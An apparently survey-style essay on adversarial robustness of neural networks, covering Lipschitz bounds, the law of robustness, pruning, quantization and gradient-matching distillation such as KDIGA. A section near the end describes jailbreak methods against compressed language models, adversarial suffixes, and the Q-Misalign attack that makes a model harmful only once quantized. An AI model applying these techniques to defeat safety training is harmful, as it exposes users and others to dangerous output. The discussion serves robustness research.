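- The Cayley transform starts from an unconstrained square matrix W, forms A = W − Wᵀ, and uses (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal.
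- For convolutions, Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley transform to the small Fourier matrix at each spatial frequency.

If all layers have the same width, the Jacobian of such a network is a product of orthogonal and permutation matrices. All its singular values are 1 at every input, so the product bound, the global constant and the local constants all equal 1. The bound also stays exact if layers get narrower towards the output, provided each matrix has orthonormal rows. It can become loose when a layer widens and a later one narrows, because the narrower layer may discard the directions that carry the signal.

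In these networks the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by √2, so widening the margins in training improves the guarantee. If teacher and student are both built this way, all their layer norms are 1 from the start, so norm matching has no effect and any difference in their guarantees comes from the margins.

Such designs limit the functions a network can represent. Luo and colleagues conclude that they may restrict a network's architecture or make it learn less efficiently, and list large transformers among the open problems. Replacing the dot products in standard attention with distances gives it a finite global Lipschitz constant, but the known bound grows with the length of the input sequence. A transformer designed this way also has to omit layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation that can be arbitrarily close to zero.

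### A recent test with prototype classifiers

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried an approach that takes less computation and encourages smoothness without building it into the network. A network φ turns each image into a short vector, called an embedding, which a simple classifier then classifies. One of the three classifiers they tried stores one example image, or prototype, per class and picks the class whose prototype has the nearest embedding. If the correct prototype is at distance 0.6 and the nearest wrong one is at 1.0, no change in the embedding smaller than (1.0 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 can alter the decision. If φ is also L-Lipschitz around the image, no change in the image smaller than 0.2/L can alter it.

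Khan and colleagues point out that lowering L has a drawback, because it also pulls the embeddings closer together and so shrinks the 0.2. In the limit, φ maps every input to the same point, so L is zero but the classifier cannot tell inputs apart.

To make φ smooth, they added Gaussian noise to each training image and penalised the network whenever the embedding moved by more than L = 0.032 times the length of the noise. They trained φ with and without this penalty, froze it, and attached a linear classifier, a support vector machine or the prototype classifier. The table gives results for the prototype classifier. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and "change needed" is the average Euclidean length of the smallest successful perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack.

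| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without the penalty | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Clean accuracy with the penalty | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Change needed without the penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Change needed with the penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Noisy pairs that break the limit | 25% | 95% | 55% |
| Average stretch (target 0.032) | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.041 |

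On MNIST, under PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20, the smoothed prototype classifier kept 53% accuracy, while every model trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed version did better under PGD but the same under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Enforcing the limit more strictly lowers clean accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. When Khan and colleagues made the penalty 100 times as heavy, clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on MNIST, but by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette.

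All three classifiers used the same frozen network φ, so their embeddings were equally smooth. On MNIST, with the penalty, the attack needed an average change of 1.79 to fool the linear classifier or the support vector machine, and 2.93 to fool the prototype classifier. Robustness therefore also depended on how the last step drew its boundaries, though some of the difference may come from the attacks, which used another loss function for the prototype classifier and only one random start. Khan and colleagues leave testing with AutoAttack for future work.

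They also stress that their robustness is empirical, not certified, since many noisy pairs break the limit. The shortfall is larger than the average stretch suggests, because random noise in a high-dimensional space points mostly away from the few directions that a network stretches most. If φ is roughly linear over the distance the noise covers, its average squared stretch is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, φ has 3,072 inputs and 64 outputs, so it has at most 64 non-zero singular values, and the largest must be at least √(3,072/64) ≈ 7 times the average stretch. This makes the local constant at least 0.56, about 18 times the target. The same calculation for MNIST, with 784 inputs and 16 outputs, gives at least 0.2, about six times the target, even though the average stretch was within the limit.

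If a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is small compared with the margin, the prediction is therefore safe within the corresponding radius, but the converse does not hold. Matching layer norms can give the student this guarantee only if the teacher's product bound is small enough and the student keeps large enough margins. Ordinary image classifiers such as LONDON's teachers are very unlikely to have a small enough bound. Networks with orthogonal layers can have one, but their students can get the same bound from their own construction, so only the margins are worth learning from the teacher.

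## What making a network smaller does to its robustness

A student can match its teacher's smoothness only if a network of the student's size can fit the data that smoothly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain assumptions, fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting it. The theorem holds for any training method, including distillation. Experiments on pruning and quantization give more direct evidence of what happens when real networks shrink.

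### The law of robustness

Take n training examples, each with an input x of d numbers and a label y between −1 and 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy. Write g(x) for the average label at input x and z = y − g(x) for the noise. The average of z², here called the noise level q, must be above zero.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L usually takes values within about L/√d of its mean, and larger deviations are as rare as under a normal distribution. Inputs with independent normal entries of variance 1/d are an example, and their length is about 1. Mixtures of many such distributions also qualify.
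- The networks share a design with p parameters of moderate size, and a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly.

Suppose a network f has a mean squared training error of at most q − η, for some η > 0, so it fits the labels more closely than the true averages g(x) do. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant then satisfies

L ≥ η·√(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

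The idea of the proof fits in four steps:

1. Expand the squared error: (f − y)² = (f − g)² − 2z(f − g) + z². The average of z² is about q and (f − g)² is never negative, so the average of z(f − g) must be at least about η/2.
2. The noise has mean zero at every input, so z times g averages to nearly zero, and so does z times any constant. The average of z·(f − mean of f) must therefore be about η/2. In other words, the network's outputs have to correlate with the noise.
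3. For a single f chosen before seeing the data, f − mean of f is typically about L/√d. Averaging n such terms with random signs gives about L/√(nd). The probability of reaching η/2 by luck is roughly exp(−ndη²/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
4. Training picks f after seeing the data, from about eᵖ essentially different functions. One of them is likely to reach η/2 only if p is at least about ndη²/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

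A network needs about n parameters to fit n noisy labels, but about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension, to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that stays fixed as n and d grow. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so nd is about 154 million.

In LONDON's most extreme pair, the teacher is a PyramidNet-200 with 26.84 million parameters and the student is a ResNet-56 with 0.86 million. Shang and colleagues call this a 17-fold compression, but by their parameter counts it is 31-fold. Both networks train on the same images, so n and d cancel in the ratio of their lower bounds, and the student's is √31.2 ≈ 5.6 times the teacher's.

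The student isn't necessarily 5.6 times as steep, because both networks can easily be above their bounds, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them is smoother. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants, (η/512)·√(nd/Q), where Q is p times a logarithm plus a small term. With normally distributed inputs, and with every other unknown set to make the bound as high as possible, it comes to about 0.013 for ResNet-56. By comparison, any function that outputs −1 and 1 at two perpendicular inputs of length 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/√2 ≈ 1.4.

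### Whether the law applies to students

The theorem covers only networks that fit their training data to below the noise level. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, consider this a weak restriction. Image classifiers with near-perfect test accuracy commonly have a lower loss on training data than on test data, so they must have memorised some noise. Kumar and colleagues also suggest counting as noise any part of the task that is hard for a given kind of network to learn.

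A student trained on soft labels may still avoid the bound, because its targets are the teacher's probabilities, which can average out some of the noise in the original labels. But the theorem holds for every network of the given design, however it is trained, so soft labels do not guarantee this. If the teacher has memorised wrong labels and the student copies them closely enough to fit the original labels below the noise level, the bound applies to the student too. It does not apply to a student too small to memorise them, which agrees with Khromov and Singh's finding that networks become less steep once they are too narrow to fit the training data.

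A lower bound also doesn't ensure that larger networks will be smooth. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified models of neural networks. The one that uses random features stays sensitive to small input changes however many parameters it has, while the other becomes about as smooth as the law allows once p reaches about nd.

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry either. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and obtains a bound of order η·√(n/p) for bounded inputs, without the factor d. The student's and teacher's bounds are both about 55 times lower as a result, so their ratio is still 5.6. Peter recovers the factor d for inputs with heavier tails than the normal distribution, provided that Q is at most 61n. For CIFAR-100 that limit is about 3 million, and Q exceeds it even for ResNet-56.

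The law is therefore a reason to expect that a small network will have difficulty memorising noisy labels while staying smooth, but it is weak evidence about any particular student.

### How compression changes the weights

Pruning sets weights to zero. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, usually the smallest, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or convolution filters. Structured pruning saves computing time more easily on ordinary hardware. Low-rank compression replaces an h × h matrix with the product of an h × k and a k × h matrix, reducing the number of weights from h² to 2hk. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them with fewer bits, and it can also round the features that pass between layers.

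Elementary linear algebra shows that these methods affect a layer's spectral norm differently:

- Removing a neuron deletes a row of the matrix, which can never raise the norm.
- The standard low-rank method drops the smallest singular values. The largest stays exactly as it was, so the network's product bound doesn't change at all.
- Setting a single weight to zero can raise the norm. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a norm of 1.41, but replacing the −1 with 0 raises it to 1.62.
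- Rounding W to W + ΔW changes the norm by at most ‖ΔW‖₂.

A network can therefore keep or lower all its layer norms and still lose robustness, because compression may also shrink its margins.

The law of robustness can give a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for pruned networks than for small networks trained from scratch. Kumar and colleagues prove a version that replaces p with an effective parameter count, equal to the number of remaining weights plus the information that the choice of weights carries about the training data. Suppose we prune the PyramidNet to 5% of its weights, or 1.34 million. If we choose those weights without looking at the data, the lower bound rises 4.5-fold. Choosing them after training can add up to 7.7 million bits of information, which would limit the rise to 1.7-fold, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is the best case, since nobody knows how much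 of that information a real pruning method uses. A student with a fixed small design has no such information to add, so its effective count is just its number of weights.

As in binary networks, each layer can amplify the rounding errors made before it. Let the original network have features h at some layer and the quantized one h′. Since (W + ΔW)h′ − Wh = W(h′ − h) + ΔW·h′, and a ReLU never increases a distance,

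error after the layer ≤ ‖W‖₂·(error before it) + ‖ΔW‖₂·‖h′‖.

If every layer adds an error of 0.1 and has a spectral norm of 2, the limit on the total error grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers. With norms of 0.5, the limit never exceeds 0.2. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) and *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) use ‖ΔW‖₂ to measure the damage from rounding and treat any value above 1 as large. That threshold is hard to justify, because a change of norm 1 matters far less in a matrix of norm 100 than in one of norm 2.

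Rounding features is riskier than rounding weights. Rounding to whole numbers can erase a difference between two values or enlarge it. For example, 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1, but 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1, so a difference of 0.02 grows 50-fold. This growth has no limit as the two values approach 0.5 from either side, so rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the guaranteed radius m/(√2·L) doesn't cover a network that rounds its features.

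### Defensive Quantization

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured this effect in an ordinary WideResNet 28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked 128 test images at different radii and compared the first layer's features for the clean and attacked versions. Rounding the features to 3 bits brought the two closer together for small perturbations, but pushed them further apart once the radius exceeded 3 brightness levels. In a VGG-16 classifier, the relative difference between clean and attacked features grew with depth, and it grew faster with fewer bits. A perturbation that rounding would remove at the input may therefore be too large to remove by the time it reaches later layers.

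They added a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² for every layer, which pulls all singular values towards 1 so that layers don't amplify perturbations. For convolutions they used the rearranged kernel, whose norm can be lower than the convolution's. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels.

| Bits per feature | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked |
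|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

At 5 bits, the ordinary network loses 0.1 points of accuracy on clean inputs but 9.1 points under attack, so a test on clean inputs alone would have missed the problem. With the penalty, rounding does no harm and may help slightly. Most of the gain comes from the penalty, since it improves the full-precision network by 9.8 points.

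But a one-step attack is weak, so the next table compares it with random noise and PGD, all at a radius of 8 levels. The networks with the defence use the penalty and 1-bit features. For the last column, Lin and colleagues ran PGD on a separately trained VGG-16 and tested each network on the resulting images.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | One-step attack | PGD | PGD from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
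| Ordinary | 94.8 | 91 | 39 | 1 | 64 |
| Ordinary, with defence | 95.9 | 94 | 53 | 4 | 50 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.6 | 86 | 46 | 44 | 83 |
| Adversarial (PGD), with defence | 87.5 | 87 | 53 | 50 | 86 |

The ordinary network classifies 91% of images correctly under random noise but 1% under PGD attacks, though both change each pixel by at most 8 levels. Testing with noise is therefore almost useless for judging robustness to attacks.

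The 9.1-point loss is also less important than it looks, because an ordinary full-precision network has almost no robustness to PGD at this radius and quantization had little to remove. Without adversarial training, the defence doesn't improve this low robustness. It also lowers accuracy from 64% to 50% against adversarial images made on the other network, although Lin and colleagues write that it consistently helps in that setting. It helps more when combined with adversarial training, adding 6 points under PGD and nearly one point on clean images. Their PGD took only 10 steps at this radius, so AutoAttack might well find more failures.

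They also tested quantization on a network made robust by adversarial training. At full precision, this ResNet-18 reached 83.5% clean accuracy and 50.5% accuracy under PGD. With 2-bit features throughout the same training, these fell to 79.0% and 48.9%. In both cases, about 60% of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly under attack, so the small loss of robustness was no worse than the loss of accuracy. The network was trained with rounding in place, which is an easier test than rounding after training.

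In the same experiment, a 2-bit network that used a different activation function, tanh, seemed to reach 71.0% accuracy under PGD, but it reached only 61.6% on adversarial images made on another network. An attack with full access to a network should be stronger, so the higher figure suggests that PGD failed because the gradients were misleading. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so attackers must replace it with an approximation. Reported robustness in quantized networks therefore needs checking with attacks that don't use the network's own gradients.

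### Weights concentrated in a few directions

Pruning and low-rank compression work best when a few neurons or singular values carry most of a layer's weight. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this property makes networks vulnerable, whether or not they are compressed. If a layer stretches a few directions strongly, an attacker can target those directions.

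Their theorem for singular values has a short proof. Let W have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₕ. Suppose the k largest make up all but a share r of their sum, and the k-th largest is (1 − s)·σ₁. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. Each of the k largest values is at least (1 − s)·σ₁, so

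k·(1 − s)·σ₁ ≤ σ₁ + … + σₖ = (1 − r)·(σ₁ + … + σₕ) ≤ (1 − r)·√h·‖W‖_F.

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by k·(1 − s) gives

‖W‖₂ = σ₁ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − s) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

As k shrinks with ‖W‖_F fixed, the layer's spectral norm may grow. For example, a layer with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1. A layer with four singular values of 5 and 96 zeros has the same Frobenius norm but a spectral norm of 5. The bound rises from 1 to 25 while the spectral norm rises only from 1 to 5, so the bound overstates the increase.

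A rising upper bound would not prove that the norm rises at all. For that we need a lower bound, which Barsbey and colleagues give in an appendix:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − h·r²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

In the example it gives the exact values, 1 and 5. It becomes useless when r exceeds 1/√h, which is 0.1 for 100 singular values.

A similar upper bound covers neurons and ℓ∞ attacks. For these attacks, a layer's largest stretching factor is the largest sum of absolute weights entering one neuron, which can grow when a few neurons dominate. To bound the whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layer bounds and correct for directions that don't line up between neighbouring layers, much as SeqLip does. For a two-class classifier, the average loss under attack exceeds the clean loss by at most the product of the attack radius, this network bound and the norm of the last layer.

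They tested the result on digits divided into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, using networks with two hidden layers of varying rank. The bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the actual increase in loss and was about ten times too high, which is much tighter than the product bounds of deep image classifiers. Layer norms rose as rank fell, but the alignment between layers showed no consistent pattern. Layer norms were therefore a fair guide to robustness in these small networks, which partly supports the idea behind norm matching.

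### Equal clean accuracy, unequal robustness

Barsbey and colleagues then trained larger networks with penalties that favour compressible weights. The clearest comparison comes from two transformers pretrained on ImageNet, a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN and a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning used a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons, and neither model had adversarial training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoPGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

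| Penalty | Swin, clean | Swin, robust | ViT, clean | ViT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% | 92.0% | 38.3% |
| 0.001 | 87.7% | 36.0% | 92.6% | 36.2% |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% | 92.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% | 89.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% | 87.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 82.9% | 11.1% |

The Swin Transformer loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 30.1 points of robust accuracy. The loss is small at mild settings but grows steeply beyond them. The ViT's robustness also barely changes up to a penalty of 0.005, but beyond that both robustness and clean accuracy fall.

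The same pattern appeared in several convolutional networks and in a CLIP model that classified images it had not been fine-tuned on. It also held for a ResNet-18 under the full AutoAttack and under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so misleading gradients are an unlikely explanation. In a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, Barsbey and colleagues compared 100 perturbations with the 20 directions that the layer stretches most. The perturbations concentrated on a few of these directions when the network was compressible, but used all 20 when it was ordinary. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a classifier on many images. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights made networks less robust to ordinary attacks but no more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

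The effect of sparsity on robustness depends on the type of sparsity. A penalty on individual weights, which produces unstructured sparsity, partly offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few neurons, but didn't help when the weight was concentrated in a few singular values. A standard penalty on neurons slightly improved a ResNet-18's robustness at weak settings, probably because it also shrinks the weights, but reduced it at stronger settings. Earlier papers disagree about whether sparsity helps or hurts robustness, and differences like these could explain some of the disagreement.

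Most of these experiments compare full-sized networks that are more or less compressible. They show that training a network to compress well can make it less robust, but they don't establish how robust a narrow student would be. The low-rank networks provide more direct evidence because their factorised layers have fewer parameters, and they also became less robust as rank fell.

### Pruning a robust network

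Adversarial training raised robustness overall in these experiments, but compressible networks still did worse than others with the same training. Barsbey and colleagues also pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard one and one trained with an added penalty that made it compressible. The compressible network did no better at any level of pruning than the standard network did unpruned. With heavier pruning, though, the standard network quickly lost both clean and robust accuracy, while the compressible one kept much more of both. Somebody who needs a heavily pruned network may therefore be better off starting with a less robust one.

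Engineers usually fine-tune a network after pruning to restore its accuracy. When Barsbey and colleagues did this with the normally trained robust network, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy as they pruned more. The same happened when they fine-tuned on attacked images. Clean accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore a poor indicator of whether a robust network is still robust after compression.

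Barsbey and colleagues reduced the damage by changing both pruning and training. They removed filters until each layer had lost the same share of its total filter norm, rather than removing the same share of filters from every layer. During training, they also penalised differences in norm among the largest 5% of filters. Together these steps preserved more clean and robust accuracy at a given level of pruning.

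Other researchers have designed pruning methods for robustness, but Barsbey and colleagues cite recent benchmarks in which such methods were only slightly better than removing the smallest weights. They examined two such methods, HARP and grouped kernel pruning, and found that both produced smaller layer norms than standard pruning, although neither was designed to. Grouped kernel pruning involves no adversarial training, so adversarial training can't fully explain the smaller norms. It would be worth testing whether a norm-matching loss, with the unpruned robust network as teacher, reduces the norms more directly.

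### Compressed language models under adversarial prompts

For language models, "robustness" means something related but different. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a robust model keeps refusing when given a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around this training in other models. *MOMAT* (2026), on defending quantized models, lists role-playing, translation and paraphrase among the jailbreak methods. An attacker using these methods may rewrite the whole prompt, whereas an image attack must stay within a radius of a few brightness levels around the original image.

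The closest counterpart to an image attack is the adversarial suffix, a string that an attacker optimises and adds to the end of a prompt. Replacing one word or word fragment still moves the model's input to a vector some distance away, so a small local Lipschitz constant gives little protection. The outcome is also harder to score than a class label. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and often use another model to judge the answers. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, shows such a judge failing on an answer written in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

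Compression can weaken refusals even without an adversarial prompt. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes how Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, after quantization to 4 bits, answered an unaltered harmful request with complete attack instructions. Removing just 10% or 20% of the weights also destabilised refusals, by an amount that depended on the model's safety training. The paper's proposed explanation is that refusal depends partly on small weights, which pruning by size removes first. If so, the mechanism differs from the one in image classifiers, where the danger comes from a few overly strong directions.

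*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) distinguishes attacks through the prompt from changes to the model itself, and counts quantization among the changes that can weaken safe behaviour without malicious intent. Attackers can also exploit quantization deliberately. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Q-Misalign, in which a model is harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once quantized, so safety tests on the full-precision model would miss the problem. Image classifiers show a milder version of this problem when quantization lowers robust accuracy but clean accuracy stays high.

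Evidence on distillation is less direct. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 language models of 3 to 235 billion parameters against 56 jailbreak techniques and concluded that further training, including distillation, may systematically weaken safety. Models in such a comparison can differ in their data and training as well as in whether they were distilled. Isolating the effect of distillation would require training the same small model with and without a teacher, giving both versions the same safety training, and comparing their attack success rates at equal performance on harmless tasks.

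## Matching input gradients instead of layer norms

Layer norms are a poor guide to how a whole network responds to a small change in its input. The Jacobian describes that response directly, and its dimensions depend only on the number of inputs and outputs, so we can compare a student's Jacobian with its teacher's entry by entry even if the two networks have different layers.

In the earlier example of two networks with equal layer norms, the norm-matching loss was zero, but the Jacobians, diag(100, 0.01) and diag(1, 1), differ by 99 in one entry. Matching Jacobians also constrains the direction of the gradients. Gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same length, so a loss on lengths would be zero even though the distance between them is 4.2. But each comparison covers only the input where we make it.

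### Earlier work on matching slopes

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, proposed training a network m to copy both the values and the slopes of a target f, by minimising

‖f(x) − m(x)‖² + ‖∇f(x) − ∇m(x)‖²

over the training inputs. Distillation suits this well, because the target is itself a network with computable derivatives. A full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, so they also gave a cheaper version that draws a random unit vector v at each step and matches only the gradient of v·f. When they distilled networks that play Atari games into smaller ones, the students agreed with their teachers more often on new game states, especially when training data were scarce.

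Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network can match any chosen values and gradients at any finite set of points. A student can therefore, in principle, match its teacher perfectly on the training images, but this does not restrict the student anywhere else.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, connected slopes with noise. Add Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ to the input, and write t and s for the outputs of teacher and student. If both networks are linear over the distance the noise covers, the difference between their outputs changes by ξ·(∇t − ∇s). The noise has mean zero, so the cross term averages out and leaves

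average of (t(x + ξ) − s(x + ξ))² = (t(x) − s(x))² + σ²·‖∇t(x) − ∇s(x)‖².

Ordinary distillation on noisy images therefore also matches gradients. In Srinivas and Fleuret's CIFAR-100 experiments, adding Jacobian matching to output matching and labels raised a small student's accuracy from 27.0% to 33.4% with five training images per class. With all 500 images per class, the same addition lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 54.6%. In deeper networks, the optimiser could not reduce the Jacobian loss, and they tentatively blamed this on vanishing second-order gradients.

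These experiments did not include adversarial attacks. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, used input gradients to transfer robustness from an adversarially trained teacher to a student trained only on clean images. They trained a third network, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's gradients from the student's. The student was trained to fool the discriminator and to minimise the squared distance between the two sets of gradients. On CIFAR-100, the student kept 21.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 23.5% for adversarial training from scratch. Without the discriminator, it kept 3.9%.

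The teacher and student were the same size in that test, so it did not involve compression. The attacks may also have been too short. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, one variant's accuracy fell from 58.8% under a five-step PGD attack to 18.7% under a 100-step attack.

### The KDIGA loss and its cost

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, dropped the discriminator and added gradient matching to ordinary distillation. They call the method KDIGA, for knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment. Its loss is

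a·CE(student, y) + b·T²·KL(student, teacher) + c·‖∇ₓCE(student, y) − ∇ₓCE(teacher, y)‖₂.

CE is the cross-entropy with the true label y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' softened probabilities. It differs from the distillation term of Hinton and colleagues only by a constant. The third term compares the gradients of the two networks' losses. Each gradient is a single vector with one entry per pixel value, whereas a full Jacobian on ImageNet has 1,000 such vectors.

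The gradient of a loss depends on confidence as well as the slopes of the logits. With two classes, its length is (1 − p) times the slope of the margin, where p is the probability of the true class. A teacher with p = 0.7 and a slope of 1 has the same gradient length, 0.3, as a student with p = 0.99 and a slope of 30. Their margins are 0.85 and 4.6, so if both networks are linear, the input is 0.85 from the teacher's decision boundary but only 0.15 from the student's. The KL term discourages this mismatch by pulling the two probabilities together.

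One training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch of images through both networks and compute each network's cross-entropy.
2. Backpropagate both losses to the pixels to get the two input gradients.
3. Add the distance between these gradients to the distillation loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the student's weights and update them.

The last part needs second derivatives, because the student's input gradient is already a derivative. Training has to backpropagate through the earlier backward pass and keep the intermediate results in memory. This roughly doubles the student's computation, and the teacher needs a backward pass too. Adversarial training usually takes more computation, since every attack step requires a forward and a backward pass. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, an epoch took 347 seconds with gradient matching, including the discriminator, and 815 seconds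 with adversarial training using seven attack steps.

In a ReLU network, the gradient term can adjust the slopes of the linear pieces, but it gives no direct signal about where one piece should end and the next begin. This is because the slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

### Would a perfect student be as robust as its teacher?

Shao and colleagues state as Proposition 1 that a perfect KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher. "Perfect" means that the loss is zero on every example in the dataset. They also assume that the networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher's prediction is guaranteed. The proof has four steps:

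1. Zero loss means that the student's outputs and loss gradients equal the teacher's.
2. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)·∇zᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The weights are the same in both networks.
3. The logits' gradients must therefore be equal too.
4. Two linear functions with equal values and gradients at x are equal throughout the region, so the student makes the same predictions there as the teacher.

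Zero loss is impossible because the loss includes the cross-entropy with the label. That term is zero only if the true class has a probability of exactly 1, which the softmax never gives for finite logits. If the probability were 1, every weight pᵢ − yᵢ would be zero and the gradients would match regardless of the slopes. The proof assumes that the weights are not all zero, so its premises contradict each other. Removing the label term from the loss would resolve the contradiction.

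Step 3 also fails with three or more classes, since two weighted sums can be equal when their parts are not. Suppose both networks give probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first class is correct. The loss gradient is then −0.4∇z₁ + 0.2∇z₂ + 0.2∇z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the logits. Let the teacher be constant near x, so all its logit gradients are zero, and let the student's be 0, 10e and −10e, where e is a vector of length 1. Both sums are zero, so the student matches its teacher in both outputs and loss gradient. But the student's margin is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so a step of just over 0.11 along e changes its prediction, while the teacher's stays the same. Matching every logit's gradient would rule out this example, as would matching the random combinations used in Sobolev training, if the match held for all of them.

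Even a repaired proof would cover only the images on which the gradients match, while users care about new ones. Both networks must also be linear over a region as large as the guaranteed radius. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) measured how far networks depart from linearity under random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The departure was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output's length for three adversarially trained teachers, whereas it kept growing in networks under ordinary training. Assuming linearity is therefore much more reasonable for robust networks, although random noise is a milder test than a search for the worst perturbation.

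### A bound that allows for imperfect matching

Proposition 2 is more useful because it needs neither a perfect student nor linear networks. For any perturbation ε of size at most δ,

|CE(student at x + ε) − CE(teacher at x + ε)| ≤ γₛ + γₜ + CE(student at x) + CE(teacher at x) + δ·‖difference between the loss gradients at x‖.

Here γₛ and γₜ are linearity gaps: the largest error, within the allowed region, from replacing each network's loss with its straight-line approximation at x. To prove the bound, write each loss at x + ε as its value at x, plus the gradient times ε, plus an error, then subtract and apply the triangle inequality. (For an ℓ∞ attack, the norm in the last term is the sum of absolute values.)

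Gradient matching shrinks the last term of the bound, but it doesn't stop the student's loss from curving upwards away from the image. A prediction is correct if its cross-entropy is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, since the true class then has a probability above one half. The bound therefore guarantees a correct prediction from the student only if the teacher's loss under attack plus the whole right-hand side is below ln 2.

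### Results on ImageNet

Shao and colleagues used a ResNet-50 teacher adversarially trained at a radius of 4/255, and attacked 1,000 test images. Accuracies in the table are percentages, and the radii are ℓ∞ distances on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.003 is less than one brightness level, and 0.01 is about two and a half levels.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | PGD, 0.003 | PGD, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
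|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ResNet-50) | 63.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-18, labels only | 68.7 | 24.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary distillation | 66.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | – | – |
| ResNet-18, KDIGA | 54.2 | 48.2 | 37.5 | 9.2 | 31.9 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50, KDIGA | 58.8 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 12.4 | – | – |
| ResNet-101, KDIGA | 60.3 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 12.7 | – | – |

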